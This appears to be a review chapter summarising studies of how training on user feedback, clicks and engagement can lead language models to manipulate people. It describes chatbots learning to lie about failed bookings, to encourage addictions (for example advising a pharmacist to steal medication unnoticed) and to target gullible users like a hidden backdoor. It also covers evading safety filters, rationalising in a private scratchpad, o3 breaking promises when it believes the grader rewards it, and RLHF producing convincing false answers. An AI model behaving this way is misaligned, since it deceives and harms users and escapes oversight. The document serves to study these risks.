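Covert influence is not necessarily weak. In an earlier test on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some users and evenly to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The users were, however, paying attention to the topic.

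Timing also exaggerates the contrast between 1 point and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but when they measured the effect of the covert remarks, many of those were days or weeks old. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point effect would have lasted. If that effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 3 points would remain after several months.

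Slow influence builds up only if new exposures arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded. Suppose each remark shifts an opinion by 0.1 standard deviations and half of the accumulated shift disappears before the next remark. The total can then never exceed 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2. If 90% survives between remarks, the limit is 1.0. In eight weeks, people in the covert group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional remarks from a chatbot do little, but much weaker evidence about a feed that shows someone similar items dozens of times a day.

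People may resist covert influence if they notice it. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others. If such reluctance eventually leads people to leave, training that rewards long-term use would discourage remarks like the chatbot's. In Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those shown warnings about its tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs towards its objective 78% less than those shown none. Because the warnings exposed both the tactics and the motive, the result does not separate the effect of recognising a technique from that of distrusting the adviser.

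These experiments also differ in what they changed. Someone who switches to a worse fitness tracker may want the same things as before but be mistaken about which tracker provides them. Giving 21 pence more to charity is a single decision, and the increase did not detectably carry over to the later decision. Opinions about policies are closer to lasting preferences, but they mix values with beliefs about what a policy would do, and factual claims could change the beliefs without changing the values.

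None of the experiments measured tastes, meaning what people enjoy and keep choosing when no chatbot is advising them. A system trained on engagement can gain much more from changing a taste than from changing a single decision, because a new taste for crime serials can raise its score every evening instead of once.

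## Language models trained on feedback from simulated users

Researchers gave the chatbots in those experiments a goal in their instructions. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings writes no such instruction. It only makes the kinds of responses that users rated highly more likely. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this kind of training can produce manipulation by itself.

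Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which are free and measure something close to what keeps customers. Until recently, most feedback for language models came from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the ratings, the model often has a good deal of information about the person it is talking to, so it can learn which tricks work on which people.

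### The training loop

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to play the users. Training went through the same cycle many times:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
2. The simulated user rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
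4. Training makes the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.
5. The updated chatbot talks with more simulated users.

The researchers stopped when ratings no longer rose, and examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

The researchers' training method, KTO, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide. Many other methods need people to compare two replies to the same message. In early experiments, a simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations produced similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be specific to KTO.

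The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. At the start it gave almost no harmful replies, except in one of the four settings. It could find better-rated behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

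### What the chatbot learned

The four settings contained 28 sub-settings, and another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Setting | Sub-settings | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12, including gambling, drinking and anger | Supporting a harmful habit the user wants to indulge | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants and events | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
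| Advice on a risky action | 8, including smoking and skipping medication | The user going ahead, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 4 political outlooks | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever, compares it to "a temporary loan", and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

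In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

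The advice setting comes closest to the theoretical examples in which a system gains later by changing someone now. The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as online bingo. The chatbot replies, and a separate program estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. If the user does, they enjoy it and give higher ratings later. The chatbot learned to make users much more likely to go ahead, although it was trained only on their ratings, not on what they did.

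None of this shows a lasting change in what anyone wants. Most of the therapy-style users already wanted to indulge the habit, and the booking users still wanted to travel. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve stronger terms for cases where a system changes people's preferences or values more deeply. The experiment is much better evidence that models can learn to manipulate users without being designed to than that they can learn to change users' preferences.

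Training on ratings made flattery and reassurance more frequent in situations where Meta's safety training had made them rare. Both were already in the human-written text Llama was trained on, so the study also doesn't show a model inventing ways to influence people.

### Singling out a few users

Every simulated user described so far gave gameable feedback, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, because users can't see an error that the software hides. It is much less reasonable for therapy-style talk, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to keep drinking.

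The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of users in the therapy-style setting. Gameable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns higher ratings than treating everyone alike.

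The word "gullible" is an obvious hint, so the researchers tried other hints in follow-up tests where half the users were gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently, and it did so faster than when the profiles described the user's character, perhaps because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

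In another test, both kinds of users began with identical messages and profiles, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded, and it made many mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others. When a chatbot can't reliably identify gameable users, it also harms some people who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior.

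### Harm that standard tests miss

Behaviour that appears with only one user in fifty is hard to find by testing a model on typical questions. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user was gameable. The therapy-style chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

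The researchers compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here training on users' ratings created one by accident. Finding it requires testing the chatbot with the kinds of users it was trained with. The company that trained it can do this, but outside evaluators usually can't.

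Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might recognise more clearly that it should not encourage theft, but it might also be better at working out which users would reward it for encouraging it. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

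### The chatbot's own explanations

The researchers also gave a trained therapy-style chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied. They showed it the same user twice, once with character traits typical of gameable users and once with traits typical of non-gameable users.

In its reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The reasoning almost never led it to give sound advice instead. The chatbot often planned to manipulate or deceive people for their own supposed benefit, and only rarely expressed an openly harmful motive. Training had never used the scratchpad, so ratings could not have rewarded these justifications directly. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do.

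Such reasoning could count as evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since it concerns how a reply will affect the user. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, so these explanations may be rationalisations. They also make manipulation harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning, because a reader would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

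### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two obvious remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the chatbot's continued training. These came from two public collections of replies that people had judged for safety and helpfulness, and they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It also improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the chatbot looked safer while still encouraging harmful habits in the therapy-style setting.

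A likely reason is that the two kinds of training data barely conflict, so the chatbot can answer the questions in the safety datasets well and still behave badly with a user who wants permission to gamble.

The other remedy was a filter. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions of the filter:

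- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of written principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with every conversation above 2 removed;
- the general instruction again, but with harmful conversations used as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere, and combining the harm score with negative examples did not combine their benefits.

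In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, a tactic that also avoided bad ratings and that the filter was less likely to catch. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

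Filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy-style and political settings, the GPT-4o-mini filter detected and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect harmful conversations. In both cases, training favours whatever pleases the user and gets past the filter, so the chatbot learns the harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

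### Longer conversations

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Looking further ahead had made more difference in Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommenders.

The researchers attribute this to their training method, which became unstable over longer conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence that longer horizons are harmless. Ten turns is also only a single conversation. Testing whether a chatbot would cultivate dependence over several months would require simulated users who return, remember earlier conversations and change in realistic ways.

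### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences with no built-in preference for harmful behaviour, unlike the users in Williams and colleagues' experiments, who rewarded specific kinds of it. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought of both versions and chose one.

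The simplest method trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. Another also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn what the audience liked about a message. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems such as false claims, and had people verify these checks. The table shows results for the method that used comments. A model only as good as the untrained version would win 50% of the contests between them.

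| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The trained models also used populist rhetoric a little more often in campaign statements, up from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common too.

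The percentage increases in the paper sound larger than these figures because most problems were rare to begin with. For example, Qwen's false claims on social media rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is too large a jump to be chance. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, but that is about three more pitches in 1,024 and could easily be chance. The abstract reports this 14% rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods.

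The overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual changes. Across both models, both methods and all five kinds of problem, 18 of 20 comparisons showed worse behavior after training. The two exceptions were Llama's false claims on social media, which decreased with both methods. Its posts still became more popular, so gaining an audience doesn't always require more false claims. Qwen produced more misleading sales pitches without winning noticeably more customers, so training may have increased some of the deception as a by-product, without helping sales.

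The audience saw only the competing messages, not the product description or news article behind them, so a false claim could make a message more attractive with little risk that anyone would notice. The booking users also lacked the information to check claims, as do many real customers and readers.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result suggests that a model can learn from simulated customers what appeals to real ones, at least in short product descriptions. It doesn't show that the false claims made the pitches appealing.

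### A general habit of pleasing the grader

A chatbot might learn a separate trick for each kind of user, or it might learn a general habit of working out what the person or program scoring it will reward and providing that. The general habit would be more worrying because it could lead to manipulation in situations that never came up in training.

In the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to other topics within the same setting, and often to different settings. This is some evidence of a general habit, but it could reflect a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which doesn't require any concept of a grader.

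*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested directly whether models have a notion of a grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The paper found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader more than earlier versions did.

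In one coding task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. Its behaviour stayed about the same when it learned that the grader rewarded completion, but it almost stopped breaking promises when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it believed would earn a high score.

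The researchers also used trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or leaders. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, behaviour changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing whatever the documents contained.

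Training a model to cheat made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, these beliefs shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

Ordinary training may have trouble removing such a habit. Whenever the grader rewards what developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims, so both get the same score and there is nothing to penalise. When the model does behave badly, penalising it may teach it only that this grader marks down that behaviour.

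The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect models to learn to work out what the grader wants when training is varied. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, each with its own shortcut, a shortcut earns reward in only one kind, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all hundred.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If so, the broad training that developers use to make models more useful could also make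 them more likely to seek reward.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run makes a model seek its grader's approval.

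It is also uncertain whether a habit of pleasing graders learned on coding tasks would carry over to conversations with users. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but in ordinary chat rely on simpler rules about what satisfies people. No experiment has yet tested whether a model with a strong habit of pleasing graders manipulates users more when told that their ratings are its score.

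### How closely simulated users resemble people

All the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments depends on simulated users who reward it, and the researchers designed those users. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that fails every time and risky actions that reliably lead to higher ratings. They wanted to show that training can produce such behaviour in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would happen in practice.

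Real people might give similar feedback because they like replies that agree with them, rate replies before the consequences are clear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose to make the chatbot worse.

The researchers' main defence is the 2% result. If a small minority of gameable users is enough, the danger remains even when most users are sensible. How far this holds depends on how easily a chatbot can recognise that minority. If a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's, it raises average ratings only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others.

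In the 2% experiment, the clue was nearly perfect because the profiles described every user as either gullible or independent. In the tests with identical opening messages, half the users were gameable, and at that proportion even a weak clue is enough. No reported test combined a tiny minority of gameable users with subtle clues, which is probably the most realistic case.

A weaker clue would be enough if other users hardly minded the harmful reply. If the reply lowered their ratings by only a tenth as much as it raised gameable users' ratings, the clue would need to be only about five times as common among gameable users. Other users mind mild flattery much less than advice to steal medication. Real training is therefore more likely to spread flattery widely than to produce a chatbot that secretly encourages a few users to steal.

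In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four language models, without knowing which was which, and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person in new conversations with the same models, using that person's background, values and stated preferences.

On average, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones. But they were bad at predicting individual preferences, picking the same favourite as the person they represented 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

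Simulated users also ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of cases and the model listed last in 7%, whereas real people showed little preference for any position. The simulated users were more alike than real people in what they talked about, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. If a chatbot learns one approach to a narrow range of simulated troubles, that approach may work on far fewer real people.

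However, real people and simulated users were both more likely to prefer a model whose replies were sycophantic, and by about the same amount. This is the comparison that matters most for manipulation. Real people also rewarded friendliness that built a personal relationship, which simulated users valued less. Tuning a model on real people's ratings made it more sycophantic too.

Simulations could understate how flattery grows over a conversation. In the conversations with real people, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model's next reply was on average less flattering. A company that tested a chatbot only on simulated users could miss an escalation that happens with people.

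Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a written profile as a simulated user, and newer simulators may be better. The manipulation experiments used even simpler simulated users, most of them played by a small model or GPT-4o-mini. Williams and colleagues considered repeating their experiment with real people but judged that this would be very costly and could be unethical in settings like addiction.

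## Text and chatbots tuned on the clicks and ratings of real people

Training a chatbot on simulated users cannot show whether real people would reward the same behaviour. Companies collect real people's reactions all the time, and some have published the results of using them to choose text or train models. In the simplest case, people wrote the text and clicks only helped choose between versions.

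### Headlines chosen by clicks

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for emotional headlines. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records of 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. For each article, writers and editors drafted several combinations of headline and picture. The site showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks. Editors watched the counts and decided when to stop the test and which version to publish. They sometimes chose a version that hadn't received the most clicks, and if no version did well enough, they could write new ones and test again.

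Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to measure how emotional words affect clicks. They analysed 12,448 tests that compared different headlines for the same article, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

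Click rates for whole headlines differed by much more than that. For one story about cannabis, a headline promising that a man's views would make "both sides angry" had a click rate of 0.79%, while one calling the question he answers "kind of important" had a rate of 0.58%.

Words linked to sadness increased clicks, but words linked to fear reduced them, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. The researchers had expected all three to increase clicks. Moral language also reduced clicks. By contrast, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* that climate videos with moral appeals got about 2% more likes relative to their views. The two studies cover different topics and countries, and the YouTube result is only a correlation. Still, a technique that increases one kind of reaction may reduce another, so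 the techniques that selection favours probably depend on which reaction a company measures.

A fault on Upworthy's servers probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the tests, according to a later notice (Matias, 2024). When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results hardly changed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a study of the archive by a second team (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues), also found that negative emotion words attract clicks, and that result held up too.

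### How strongly clicks select for framing

Upworthy's tests resemble framing experiments, because the article stayed the same while its description changed. But they are less controlled than the disease problem, in which both descriptions contain the same facts. One Upworthy headline might include a detail that another leaves out, so readers may have been responding to information as well as wording.

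Each test also selected only weakly for any single word. A headline in Robertson and colleagues' data received about 52 clicks on average, and chance alone would typically move that count by about seven. An extra negative word adds about one click. If two headlines differed only in that word, the more negative one would win about 55% of the time. An editor who always published the winner would slowly drift towards negative wording, probably without noticing the pattern.

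The study does not show that Upworthy's headlines drifted in this way. Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones, and the site presented itself as a source of good news. The tests do establish that negative wording drew more clicks, even among readers who came for something positive. People wrote every version, so this is not a case of software discovering the technique.

Readers may also have become used to the style. Later headlines got far fewer clicks than early ones, a decline much larger than the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new, though other changes to the site could also have reduced clicks. If techniques become less effective with use, a system that can keep producing new wording has an advantage over one with a fixed set of them.

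### Advertising text trained on clicks

A program that learns from millions of comparisons can pick up patterns that are too weak to show in a single test. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a program at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. An advertiser types an advertisement, a language model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser chooses which to use. Meta's first models for this tool imitated rewritten advertisements that the company had selected. The new one, AdLlama, learned from clicks in two stages:

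1. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that people had written. The two in each pair differed only in their main text, and one had a higher click rate. A reward model, which is a program that predicts people's reactions, learned to tell which one that was.
2. The language model wrote new advertisements, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring wording more likely.

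The reward model picked the more-clicked advertisement in only about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but this was enough to train the model that wrote the advertisements. The researchers penalised length because the writing model tended to write too much. After a certain number of training steps, its text became repetitive or irrelevant while its scores kept rising, so they used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version.

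Meta then ran a ten-week test in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, who received either AdLlama or the best imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 13%), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text. Meta's delivery system favours versions that perform well, so the extra versions may account for some of the gain.

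The published analyses count clicks, views, advertisements and versions. They don't compare the wording of the two models' text, so it is unknown whether AdLlama gained clicks by describing products more clearly, by adding urgency, or by promising too much. Meta could investigate this by checking both models' text against a list of influence techniques, as researchers have done with chatbots.

Sales data would help separate these explanations. If people click on a misleading advertisement and then leave, clicks rise without a matching rise in sales. The researchers acknowledge that they trained on clicks as a stand-in for sales, because sales are too rare to give a clear signal.

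AdLlama's training did little to reward changing anyone's lasting tastes. The model was scored on predicted clicks for a single advertisement, and it wrote without information about the person who would see that advertisement. It also learned from a fixed set of advertisements written by people. The researchers suggest that a future version could learn from the results of its own advertisements and try styles absent from the old data. That would be a much better test of whether clicks alone can lead a program to new techniques, although a language model would still start with what it had already learned about advertising.

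### Answers that look right

Clicks show what interests people, but not whether their interest is justified. Researchers can check people's judgements by using questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots on such judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether RLHF makes a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing.

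In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions with different reward models. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

In the other task, the model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgements of these programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its automatic tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

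The researchers then had real people judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They didn't know which model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
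| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs themselves became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazy.

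Before training, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself halfway through an argument. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model began to write code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

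The programming result follows partly from the design of the reward, because a program that passes the easy tests gets the full reward even if it fails the hard ones. It's also unclear whether the code became harder to read because this fooled people or because training never rewarded clarity. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

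### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that much of the paper's result may come from major bugs, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim.

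Carroll also co-wrote the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users, so this criticism comes from someone who takes the danger seriously. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward a chatbot for misleading people, but they dispute whether this study shows it happening under ordinary conditions.

The corrected experiment covers only one of the settings, so it doesn't refute the results in the others. But the figures in the table can no longer be used to estimate the effects of normal training. At most, they show how training a model on a badly flawed reward affected human judgement. Kirk and colleagues found that tuning on real people's ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Their finding doesn't depend on this code and is now the safer evidence that models can game real people's approval.

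### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Wen's models and AdLlama each went through a single course of training. A company can instead release a model, train the next version on people's reactions to it, and repeat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 such cycles at Meta between January 2024 and April 2025. The chatbots play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and companionship. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement.

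In each cycle, Meta sampled conversations, and paid annotators judged which possible replies were more engaging. Meta trained reward models on these comparisons, then trained the next chatbot first on high-scoring replies and then by reinforcement learning. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. Meta used these predictions to help select training examples, but not as the reward in reinforcement learning.

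The first seven versions came before the public launch. Meta compared each of the next eight with the model then in use, in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. Breadth measures how regularly people used the chatbots during the week. Depth measures how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
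| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, although neither change for version 8 was statistically significant. Some gains came from new features. In a separate test, letting users ask for pictures increased breadth by 1.7%, which could account for all of version 9's gain in breadth.

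Version 12 shows how reward model scores can mislead developers. The reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet people used it less. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well instead of replies that users liked. Meta then set a limit of 65% for this figure, with 60% as the ideal. The limit is only a rough guide, since version 14 reached 68.1% and produced the largest gain in breadth.

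### Habits that came with engagement

The chatbots picked up several habits that Meta had not asked for. They overused phrases such as "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", each of which appeared in about 3% to 4% of replies. Meta removed many of these phrases from the training data, which reduced them by 60% in public use.

Emojis were harder to control. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the scores. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversation and amplifying the habit. A habit can therefore grow during training even when it does not affect the reward, so its growth does not prove that users or raters rewarded it.

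Users' approval was also biased, because people often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that predicted thumbs up therefore learned to favour flattery. It also undervalued clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before reacting. Nie and colleagues compare the bias towards flattery to ChatGPT's sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how that sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

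This was one reason Meta kept thumbs-up feedback out of the reinforcement learning reward. The company also tracked tone, length and formatting, filtered unsafe and private material, and had testers try to provoke harmful replies before each release. These safeguards address offensive content, poor style and over-optimization against reward models. None of the published measures covers loneliness, dependence, or whether users were glad they had spent the time.

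### Short training inside a longer contest

Meta's reinforcement learning rewarded the chatbot only for its next reply in a fixed conversation. By itself, this did not reward the chatbot for building user habits that would increase engagement days later. But Meta also chose between training methods by comparing engagement over a week. In these comparisons, training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised engagement depth by 10.6%, and changing the training algorithm raised engagement breadth by 1.5%.

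These week-long tests are a slow form of the selection that led Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners to act for future reward. The selection pressure is much weaker at Meta, which compared a modest number of versions over more than a year, and a week gives users' tastes little time to change.

### Better service, better appearances or changed people

More engagement could mean that a system serves people better, only appears to, or has changed what they want. The four projects differ in which of these they could have detected.

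| | Better service | Better appearance | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy's headline tests | No | Yes, because the article stayed the same | No |
| Meta's advertising test | No | Partly, because only the suggested wording differed | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, by checking answers | Yes, by comparing approval with accuracy | No |
| CharacterFlywheel | Partly | Not separately from better service | No |

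A more appealing headline can still serve readers, for instance by helping them find an article they value. Upworthy's archive records clicks but not what readers thought afterwards, so researchers can't use it to measure how often this happened. It also doesn't track individual readers, so researchers can't tell from it whether months of sad headlines made anyone like them more.

Wen and colleagues had the best design for separating real from apparent improvement, but there are doubts about how they trained their models. Their evaluators judged each question only once, and the researchers measured the evaluators' beliefs about the answers, not their preferences.

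Some evidence suggests that Meta's chatbots improved in ways users would endorse. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as judged by another language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But most of that improvement came before the public launch, and the largest gains in engagement came later. Those later gains could reflect livelier conversation, more effective flattery or a growing habit, and a seven-day count of use would not show which.

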